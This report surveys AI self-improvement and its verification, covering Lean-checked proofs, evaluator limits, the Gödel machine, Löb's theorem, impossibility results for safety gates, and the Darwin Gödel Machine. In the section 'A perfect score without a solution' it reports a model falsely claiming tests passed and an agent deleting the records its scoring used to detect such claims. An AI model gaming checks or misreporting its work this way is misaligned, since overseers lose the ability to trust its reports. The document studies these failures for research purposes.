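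On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published an operator that is a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which an internal version of its model Claude had found. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The Lean version is only 3,753 lines long, and three separate kernels accepted it in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a step-by-step explanation of the construction. In this case people could follow the whole argument as well as check it by machine.

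### When the test needs a laboratory

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 Models Demonstrate Intrinsic Protein-Design Capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind, or stick, to one of five target molecules, and specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs, or one in nine, bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*, *OpenAI Says 11% of Protein Designs Bound to Targets* (2026).

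A success rate of 11% gives a system plenty to learn from, and it is harder to cheat on a binding test than to mislead a judge who reads an essay. The difficulty is that laboratory results arrive slowly. AlphaProof's training took about a million updates, whereas if a laboratory needed a week to make and test each batch of proteins, a system could learn from only 52 batches a year. Testing more designs at once would make each batch more informative, but the next batch would still depend on the results. Binding is also only an early requirement for a medicine, and testing whether a medicine is safe and effective in people takes years.

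Generating hypotheses faster can lengthen the queue for testing. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. These figures are self-reported, and the survey can't show that AI caused the changes in backlogs.

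A research group's backlog of untested hypotheses could grow even while its research speeds up. Suppose a group thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two. If AI helps it think of fifteen and test nine, it learns more each month, but its backlog grows by six. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

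Some laboratory problems have a faster evaluator because scientists have already done the experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Researchers can score a program like this on DNA whose sequence they already know, without running a new experiment for every change.

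### Replacing the experiment with a prediction

Another way to avoid the wait is to train a model to predict the result of an experiment and use its predictions as scores. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what this costs when a system generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *G* be a candidate's true quality and *P* its predicted score, both measured on a standard scale, with correlation *ρ* between them. If both follow a bell curve, then

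*G* = *ρP* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *Z*,

where *Z* is noise unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score doesn't favour high or low noise, so the expected quality of the chosen candidate is *ρ* times the expected highest score. With a correlation of 0.5, the system gets half the benefit that a perfect evaluator would give.

Making up for an imperfect evaluator takes many more candidates, because the highest score rises slowly as their number grows. To match a perfect evaluator choosing from 16 candidates, an evaluator whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality would need roughly 3,000.

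Real evaluators can do worse than this, because a search may find candidates that score well for the wrong reasons. Reddy M and Karmakar had a system search for short programs that reproduced the outputs of a hidden program. When they chose candidates by running them, the average share of correct outputs rose from 8% with one candidate to 83% with 2,048. When they used a predictor that looked only at surface features, the share peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 10% at 2,048. In a larger set of programs, the predictor's results levelled off instead of falling, and the formula poorly predicted the size of those results.

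In a separate experiment that trained a language model, a fixed predictor's scores kept rising while the model's performance fell by 90%. When Reddy M and Karmakar updated the predictor with real results for 10% of the outputs, final performance was six times as high. For a laboratory, this suggests regularly testing a sample of designs and using the results to correct the predictor. But running a short program is a far simpler test than a biological experiment, so the right proportion to test could be very different.

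In creative writing and other open-ended work, there may be no experiment whose result a system could predict. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that studies of language models that generate their own training tasks concentrate on fields with checkable answers. They also tested nine models as judges on 150 examples designed to reveal a preference for length, formatting or a confident tone. The models chose the better answer 36 to 54% of the time without explicit marking criteria, and 64 to 84% of the time with them. Explicit criteria can therefore make a field more checkable, though even the best judge was still wrong about one time in six.

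### Whether the gains spread

There is some evidence that training on checkable tasks also improves performance on other tasks. If it didn't, other fields would fall steadily further behind. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to put bugs into real software and to repair them. During training, the model learned what a repair had to achieve only from tests that a computer could run. It then improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two benchmarks that describe bugs in plain English, and did better than a model trained on descriptions that people had written or selected.

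This shows that the skill carried over to a different way of stating the problem. But both kinds of task were still programming, and automatic tests scored both.

OpenAI's olympiad mathematics team chose general training methods over tools built for mathematics, hoping to improve reasoning in several fields at once, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The protein designs are better evidence that general models can do useful work outside mathematics and programming. They don't show how much of that ability came from training on checkable tasks, because such models also learn from a great deal of scientific text.

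Better proposals help even when the evaluator stays the same. In the earlier example of a gate with a 5% false acceptance rate, only 15% of accepted changes were real improvements. If training elsewhere raised the share of good proposals from 1% to 5%, that figure would rise to about 49%. The same training would also reduce the number of failed laboratory experiments, but each experiment would take as long as before. *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) nevertheless describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks.

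### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a badly stated theorem, and the mistake in the statement can be hard to notice. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 in the natural numbers, the answer is 0, because these numbers include no negatives. Someone who translates a problem into Lean without allowing for this can write a statement that is false, or one that is true for an uninteresting reason.

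Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, but a person still has to do it. For the matrix result, OpenAI put the theorem in a short, readable file for use with Comparator, a program that checks whether a proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only the standard axioms. Maier read the file and saw that the formal theorem leaves out division, without having to read hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

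The audit of the invariant subspace proof shows how to test a statement more actively. Mathematicians had found similar operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles, so a theorem about those spaces would not have been new. Go Check Yourself expanded every definition and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. It then deleted the word "closed" from the formal statement, which makes the theorem false. If *T* is the operator and *x* is any nonzero point, the linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on form an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space. Lean correctly rejected the proof of the altered theorem.

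Even when the statement is right, the checker doesn't show which results matter. The matrix paper also shows that circuits testing whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than in direct proportion to the size of their input, which researchers had been trying to prove for decades. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed this until the outside researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed it out. OpenAI's Lean proof covered only the special networks in the matrix argument, so Go Check Yourself adds a checked proof that extends the result to ordinary circuits.

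### What a correct proof shows about its author

A correct proof is also weak evidence of how reliable its author is on other problems. The collection with the matrix result also included three algebraic geometry papers that OpenAI withdrew in October, after someone found a sign error. Nobody had translated those three into Lean. A reader who saw only the checked proofs could not have estimated how often the unchecked ones were wrong.

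Success rates are equally hard to judge from a list of successes. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to solve its ten problems in August would cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per problem. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Lean would accept ten correct proofs whether they came from ten attempts or a thousand.

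The proofs also don't show how a model will behave on a different kind of task, or when nobody checks its work. To prove that the system itself behaves as it should, someone would first have to state formally what that behavior is, which is far easier for a small program than for a language model.

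## The Gödel machine: changing only what is proved better

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. A Gödel machine would check changes to itself with a proof checker, the kind of tool AlphaProof uses to check its answers. It could rewrite any of its software, including its learning method, its search for proofs and its goal, so it is a design for recursive self-improvement in the full sense.

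### How the machine decides to change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the machine two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's own starting software, including the proof searcher
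- whatever its designers know about the environment, which may be only probabilities
- the rewards it can receive and the costs of acting and computing
- the goal

The goal is usually to collect as much reward as possible over the rest of the machine's life. At time *t*, the value of being in a given state is

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + …],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, the sum runs to the end of the machine's life, and E is the average over everything the environment might do. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to prove that

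*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*).

The proof searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines or recording what is in the machine's memory, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. If it proves that a rewrite is better before time *t*, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching for something better. If a quick improvement would rule out a much larger one that the searcher would find an hour later, waiting has the higher value, so the machine cannot prove that switching is better. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for an alternative, provided that the axioms don't contradict each other.

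The machine can replace its goal only if the replacement is better according to its current goal, so it can't switch to a false goal with easy rewards. It can still make surprising changes, such as deleting its proof searcher, which it might do to save time if repeating one simple action as fast as possible earned the most reward.

### Safe relative to its axioms

Axioms can be false even if they don't contradict each other. For example, a machine whose axioms rule out memory failures could "prove" that it should remove its error correction. Schmidhuber suggests describing the hardware with probabilities, which helps only if the probabilities are roughly right.

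The proof also preserves the goal exactly as written. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. A machine with this goal would benefit from any rewrite that made both bits 1 more often, whether or not the event they were meant to report had happened. The proof that such a rewrite was better would be valid, even when the rewrite was reward hacking.

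Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because its search for proofs would be so slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every short program that might write a useful proof, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of one in 10²⁰. On a computer that runs a billion steps per second, that program would advance one step about every 3,000 years. This delay is a constant factor that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, so the search still counts as optimal in the theory of algorithms. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to prove that the new one is better.

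Schmidhuber's list of common questions includes the objection that automated theorem proving is too hard. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened that objection, but a better theorem prover still needs axioms. To prove that a rewrite will raise future reward, the machine needs a formal description of its world accurate enough to compare two possible futures. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems designers should add to the axioms to make a practical machine. Later systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, kept the name but use tests instead of proofs to evaluate changes. Another is the approximation built from coding agents in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues.

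### Löb's theorem

Even with unlimited computing and true axioms, a system that relies on proof has trouble trusting a successor that does the same. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and write *T* ⊢ *P* for "*T* proves *P*". Because *T* can express statements about its own proofs, it also contains a statement □*P*, which means "there is a proof of *P* in *T*". Löb's theorem is:

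if *T* ⊢ (□*P* → *P*), then *T* ⊢ *P*.

The statement □*P* → *P* means "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". According to Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for statements *P* that it can already prove. If *P* is "0 = 1", then □*P* → *P* amounts to the claim that *T* is consistent. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove "0 = 1", so it cannot prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

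The proof uses a self-referring sentence. Suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

1. Gödel's method provides a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
2. If *T* proves *L*, then it also proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". It can also prove that it proves *L*, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. Together these give a proof of *P*. *T* can express this whole argument, so *T* ⊢ (□*L* → □*P*).
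3. Combining this with the assumption gives *T* ⊢ (□*L* → *P*).
4. But □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and it therefore also proves □*L*.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give *T* ⊢ *P*.

### Why an agent cannot trust a copy of its own reasoning

Suppose an agent that acts only when *T* proves that the action is safe is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The agent can't work out all of the successor's actions in advance, since a successor that predictable would be of little use. It needs a general argument: the successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe, so any action it takes will be safe.

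The last step of this argument is □*P* → *P*, where *P* is the statement that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, *T* can justify that step only for actions it can already prove safe, so the agent would have to do the successor's work itself. The successor will never take an action that *T* can't prove safe, but *T* can't prove this either. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if *T* proved that there was even one statement it couldn't prove, it would also prove its own consistency.

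Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They describe agents as "tiling" if they will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. Löb's theorem obstructs the most obvious way to design such an agent.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites can't undo the benefits of the first, because the proof that the first is useful already covers all the changes that follow from it. This is correct if the machine finds such a proof. But if the rewritten machine will keep acting on proofs from the same axioms, the first proof must show that acting on such proofs leads to good results. For example, Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster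 search is valuable only if the rewrites it finds are improvements, and the axioms can't establish this in general.

### Ways round the obstacle

One way is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let *T*₁ be the system *T* plus the axiom that everything *T* proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can trust a successor that uses *T*. Adding more levels allows more generations, but each generation loses a level, so an agent that starts with 100 levels can approve a chain of only 100 successors. Each version can also prove less than the one before it, although self-improvement is supposed to make each version more capable.

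Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways to avoid the loss, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying problem. An agent that trusts its successor too easily can also fail. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time it likes. If it and every later agent can prove that their successors will make sure the button is pressed, each can leave the job to the next, and the button may never be pressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

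A simpler solution is to keep the proof checker fixed and run every successor's proofs through it. The checker then checks a proof of *P* itself, so nobody has to assume that unseen proofs are reliable. AlphaProof and Lean divide the work this way. The drawback is that the checker never improves, and it must be able to process every proof that a much more capable successor produces.

Another possibility is to stop requiring certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for such agents, which choose whatever has the highest expected value. The agents follow updateless decision theory, meaning that they act in the way they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

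In the first result, the agent chooses a complete plan covering every situation. Demski and colleagues assume that a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. A plan with self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already planned everything doesn't need to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict.

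In the second result, the agent makes one choice at a time, and Demski and colleagues must assume that its separate choices never work against each other. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose an agent must press either a green or a red button, twice, with its memory erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, although pressing green twice would pay more. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such cases never arise comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

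The Löbian obstacle rules out the hope that a system could certify all its descendants in advance by proving that its own reasoning is sound. It doesn't prevent today's companies from improving their models, because no company decides whether to train a successor by proving a theorem in a single formal system.

### No gate is perfect for every program

The Gödel machine avoids bad changes by rejecting every change that it can't prove to be good, so it may miss real improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that some such compromise is unavoidable. Suppose that a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate reads the current program and a candidate, and must always reach a decision. No such gate can accept every candidate with a higher score and reject all the others.

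To see why, suppose the current program scores 0 and a candidate program runs the gate on itself. (A program can obtain its own code, as the Gödel machine does.) The candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the current one or rejects an improvement.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues extend it to a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list, and to randomized gates with an error rate of at most one third. Keeping the gate's code secret can stop a particular proposer from constructing the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

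A gate that requires proof never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. In this example, proving that a candidate is better than the current program requires proving that the current program scores 0. That may require proving that the current program runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

Limits on the evaluation restore the guarantee. If the gate considers a fixed number of candidates and gives each a fixed time to run, it can run them all and keep one that scores higher than the current program. The troublesome candidate now fails because it has to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the time allowed for one candidate. Moser and colleagues have formalised the main theorems in Lean.

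However, this guarantee covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that get worse while their measured scores rise. With ten tasks, for example, the first program solves all ten but takes too long on each, so its measured score is 0. Each new version solves one more task quickly and stops solving another. After five rounds, the measured score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve falls from 10 to 5. Comparing each version with the first, as Hamm and Zhang recommend for other losses, would not reveal the decline because the first version has the lowest measured score. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

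The falling true score matters more in practice than the impossibility theorem, which doesn't directly apply to real gates because they already have time limits and finite numbers of candidates. Successive programs can get worse without self-reference or any attempt to deceive the gate, as long as what the gate measures differs from what its designers want.

### Keeping the total risk finite

Even a low rate of false acceptance adds up over many changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a system could go on changing forever while the total risk stays limited. For the *n*th proposed change, let *b*ₙ be the chance that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and *a*ₙ the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

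*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ + … is finite, and *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … is infinite.

Any constant error rate above zero fails the first condition. If *b*ₙ is always 1%, the chance that the gate rejects 1,000 unsafe changes in a row is about 1 in 23,000. But if *b*ₙ is 1% divided by *n*², the tenth unsafe change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance and the hundredth has a 1 in a million chance. Over all *n*, these chances add up to about 0.016, so the chance that the gate ever accepts an unsafe change is below 2%. The second condition rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything.

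Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict for many classifiers, which are gates that sort changes into safe and unsafe using a few measured features. The proof assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features, so the gate can't become stricter without rejecting more safe changes. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can then accept at most 9% of safe ones, and a gate that accepts one unsafe change in a million can accept at most 87 safe changes in a million. The conflict holds if *b*ₙ falls like 1/*n*ᵖ for any *p* greater than 1, such as 1/*n*². If *b*ₙ falls more slowly but its sum is still finite, a classifier can sometimes meet both conditions.

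As an alternative, Scrivens proposes a verifier that measures how far a change moves the system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. If the current version has a safety margin *m*, and moving the parameters by one unit can reduce that margin by at most *L*, then any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. The verifier can accept such changes forever without accepting an unsafe one.

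This is less useful than it seems, because a safe change need not be an improvement, and the gate would accept endless changes that made the system slightly worse. If the centre of the safe region stays fixed, the system can never move further than *m*/*L* from where it started. The comparison with classifiers is also uneven, because the verifier succeeds by having better information. The safe region contains no unsafe changes, so safe and unsafe changes don't overlap there if a gate has access to all the parameters. A classifier with the same access could use distance as a feature and accept exactly the same changes.

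Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by varying 147,456 added parameters. The test counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the chosen region passed, but a model could pass even if it had become considerably worse at predicting text. *L* was also an estimate rather than a proven limit. It implied a safe distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53, so the 50 successes are weak evidence that the formula works.

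The requirement of a finite total also fits real development poorly. The total risk from training ten successors is always finite, so what matters is how large it is. If a gate had the 10% false-acceptance rate of the language-model judge that Wang and Qi tested, and its errors were independent, it would have an 88% chance of accepting at least one of 20 unsafe changes. Very low rates are also hard to confirm. As with rare failures in Go, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests, and here each test needs an unsafe change like those future versions will propose. The condition is therefore most useful as a warning that a gate good enough for ten changes may not be for ten thousand.

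### Proofs about ordinary software

Proof works much better on ordinary software. Experts can prove that a program has a particular security property, although this can take years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

Suppose someone proves that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing could not establish this, because even a 16-byte input has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10²² years.

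Such a guarantee does not cover larger inputs or a version of the program that does several things at once, and a program that avoids memory errors can still give wrong answers. But engineers can read these limits and decide whether they matter. They also don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a separate program can check it.

A gate based on proof could protect the software around a self-improving system. Whenever a model proposes a faster version of a program, the gate could require a proof that the new version has no memory errors. This would preserve that one property through any number of changes, but the proof wouldn't show that the new version was better overall or what kind of model had written it.

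A proof can also show that no successor will be able to do a particular thing, without anyone examining the successors. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives a small example with programs built from logic gates, which combine two inputs of 0 or 1 into one output. A repair agent could change some of the gates to AND, OR or XOR, but the final gate was locked as AND. Lu chose a target program that must output 1 when the first half of its inputs are all 1 and the second half are all 0. All three types of gate turn two 0s into a 0, so on this input the second half always sends a 0 to the final AND gate. The program therefore outputs 0, and no agent can reach the target under these rules, however well it searches.

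When Lu allowed changes to every gate in programs with eight inputs, feedback about failed attempts reduced the average number of checks needed from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent could reach the same 2,187 programs with or without it. So a system can perform much better without being able to do anything new, and a proof of what it cannot do remains valid as it improves. But the proof holds only if someone enforces the restrictions. It also doesn't show whether the permitted actions are good ones, and those actions include a great deal for a language model that can write and run its own code.

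### Why "well-behaved" has no comparable specification

Memory safety is provable because engineers can define it exactly. A program must never read or write outside the memory assigned to it, and the rules of the programming language determine what each instruction does to that memory. A neural network is also a precise mathematical object, so some statements about it are just as exact. For example, researchers can sometimes prove that changing every pixel of an image by less than a certain amount will not change a small classifier's answer.

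Nobody knows how to write "this model does not deceive people" in the same form. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what is true, what the model represents as true and what the listener will conclude from it. The same instructions for handling a dangerous chemical may protect a laboratory worker or help a poisoner. A formal specification would have to define these differences for every conversation and every sequence of actions, including situations nobody imagined when writing it.

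A precise specification would not be enough on its own. "The model never outputs this particular password" is easy to state, but proving it for a large language model would require reasoning about billions of trained parameters with no readable structure. A simple filter on the output would be much easier to verify than the model, but no simple filter can recognise every deceptive answer.

Developers can replace the missing specification with something measurable, as Scrivens did by using perplexity to define safety. They can also have another model judge whether an answer is acceptable. They might then prove that a system always gets the judge's approval before it acts, but the proof would be only as useful as the judge. Lu points out that a learned judge needs a separate argument that its approvals are correct.

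## Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run software, including its own code. It changes its code, tries the new version on programming tasks and records the score, whereas the original Gödel machine has to prove that a change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a proof is impossible in practice, because the effect of a change depends on the model and the task. For example, a testing tool that suits one kind of project may confuse the agent in another.

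The agent edits only its scaffold, meaning the code, instructions and tools around the language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) points out that scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the model itself.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Each run starts with one simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, which can only replace a whole file at once. The system then repeats this cycle:

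1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, its record of a task it failed and the tests for that task. It then describes one general improvement.
3. **Edit.** The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this improvement to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. **Score.** On the main benchmark, the new agent attempts 10 tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of them and is among the two best so far, it attempts another 140.
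5. **Store.** The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring gets the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working offspring therefore has about the same chance of being selected as an agent that solves a fifth and has no offspring. A working agent's chance is zero only if it solves every task. Keeping weak agents eligible matters because they can produce useful changes. Twice in the lineage of the best agent on the main benchmark, an agent scored lower than its parent, and a rule that kept only higher-scoring agents would have ended the lineage at the first drop.

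The system could change only the agent that made the edits. The rest of the improver was fixed, including the language models, the diagnosis step, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents and storing agents.

### What the edits achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

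The edits were ordinary software improvements. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single piece of text instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

Selection probably inflated some of the scores. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare agents, and 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier. The SWE-bench result may also be somewhat high, because it comes from tasks that the system used for selection.

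How much the edits helped also depended on the model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent 19.0%. But the best Polyglot agent, which the system had developed using OpenAI's o3-mini, barely outperformed the starting agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 36.8% against 35.6%.

Three comparison runs each removed one part of the method.

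| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. When it had an archive but the starting agent made every edit, its SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the editor to improve. The remaining 11 points may partly reflect higher spending, because the full run cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on the fixed-editor run.

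### Later systems

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which appeared at about the same time, edits its whole codebase. Its score on 50 SWE-bench problems rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 problems.

These successors mostly changed how the search works. The Huxley version chooses agents by the performance of their descendants as well as their own, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine improves a reviewer alongside the coding agent, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains. The diagnosis step usually looks at one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead compares evidence from several tasks and lines of descent before each edit, and reports better results at lower cost on both benchmarks.

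The highest scores listed in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) are 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. The system that achieved them uses a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A newer model can raise scores without any self-improvement, so these figures don't show how much the methods have improved.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, preventing false claims about testing. When a task produced a very long record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, although it had run nothing. They scored each new agent on how well it prevented these claims, with a maximum score of 2.

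One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two edits, because it had gone against its instructions and removed the records that the scoring code used to detect false claims. The model could still make false claims without lowering the score.

This was reward hacking. It happened even when the agents couldn't see the scoring code while they edited themselves, and it was more common when they could. People can use the archive to trace a suspicious score to the edit that produced it, but it is easy to accept a perfect score without checking.

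### Agents that write their own tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine used external benchmarks, but many tasks have no benchmark, so an agent may have to write its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to write programs that play five Atari games. Each model had ten rounds to revise both its program and its tests. The researchers then ran the final programs in hidden games under somewhat different conditions, such as a chance that the game would repeat the previous move.

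All 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in the hidden games. Six of those 15 were Pong programs, which were only slightly worse than random because random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest was one of the clearer failures. It got full marks on the model's own tests but scored 0 in the hidden game, compared with 68 for random play and about 42,000 for a human player.

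Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one and then lost it. One DeepSeek program for Breakout reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, yet it scored nearly full marks on the model's own tests throughout. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because a model that misunderstands a game can build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence visible to the agent. Let *α* be the chance that the gate rejects a harmless edit, and *β* the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

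*α* + *β* ≥ 1 − *D*,

where *D* measures how well the visible evidence separates the two kinds of edit. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any observable result has after a harmless edit and after a harmful one. Suppose the agent's tests pass after 98% of harmless edits and 95% of harmful ones, and no other evidence separates them better. Then *D* is 0.03, and the two error rates must add up to at least 97%. Asking the agent to examine the same evidence more carefully can't change this. The theorem doesn't show that an agent's evidence is always this poor, but the Atari results suggest that it often is.

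As a remedy, Guo and colleagues added an outside check that compared each new program with the current one in hidden games. If the new program was clearly worse, the check restored the old program and tests. The agent saw only whether its change had been accepted. All six models in the main Breakout experiment finished with higher average scores with the check than without it. Five of the six did worse when the agents could also see their scores on the check than when those scores were hidden. However, each average came from only three runs, and the results varied widely.

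A smaller experiment gave every method the same number of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that relied on the agent's own tests but could restore the previous version, and 15.4 with the outside check. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from being able to restore the previous version. The outside check also made mistakes, such as accepting an edit that raised the check's own measure from 12.7 to 14.2 while the program's score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

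### How self-modification can weaken safety

A gate that measures only task success won't reject an edit for making the agent less careful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways in which agents improve themselves: retraining their model, storing memories, making tools and reorganising their workflow. It found safety losses in all four and called the problem "misevolution".

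In the memory experiment, a coding agent summarised what it had learned from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find the sequence of steps that let an agent solve the most programming exercises. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write harmful software and measured how often they refused.

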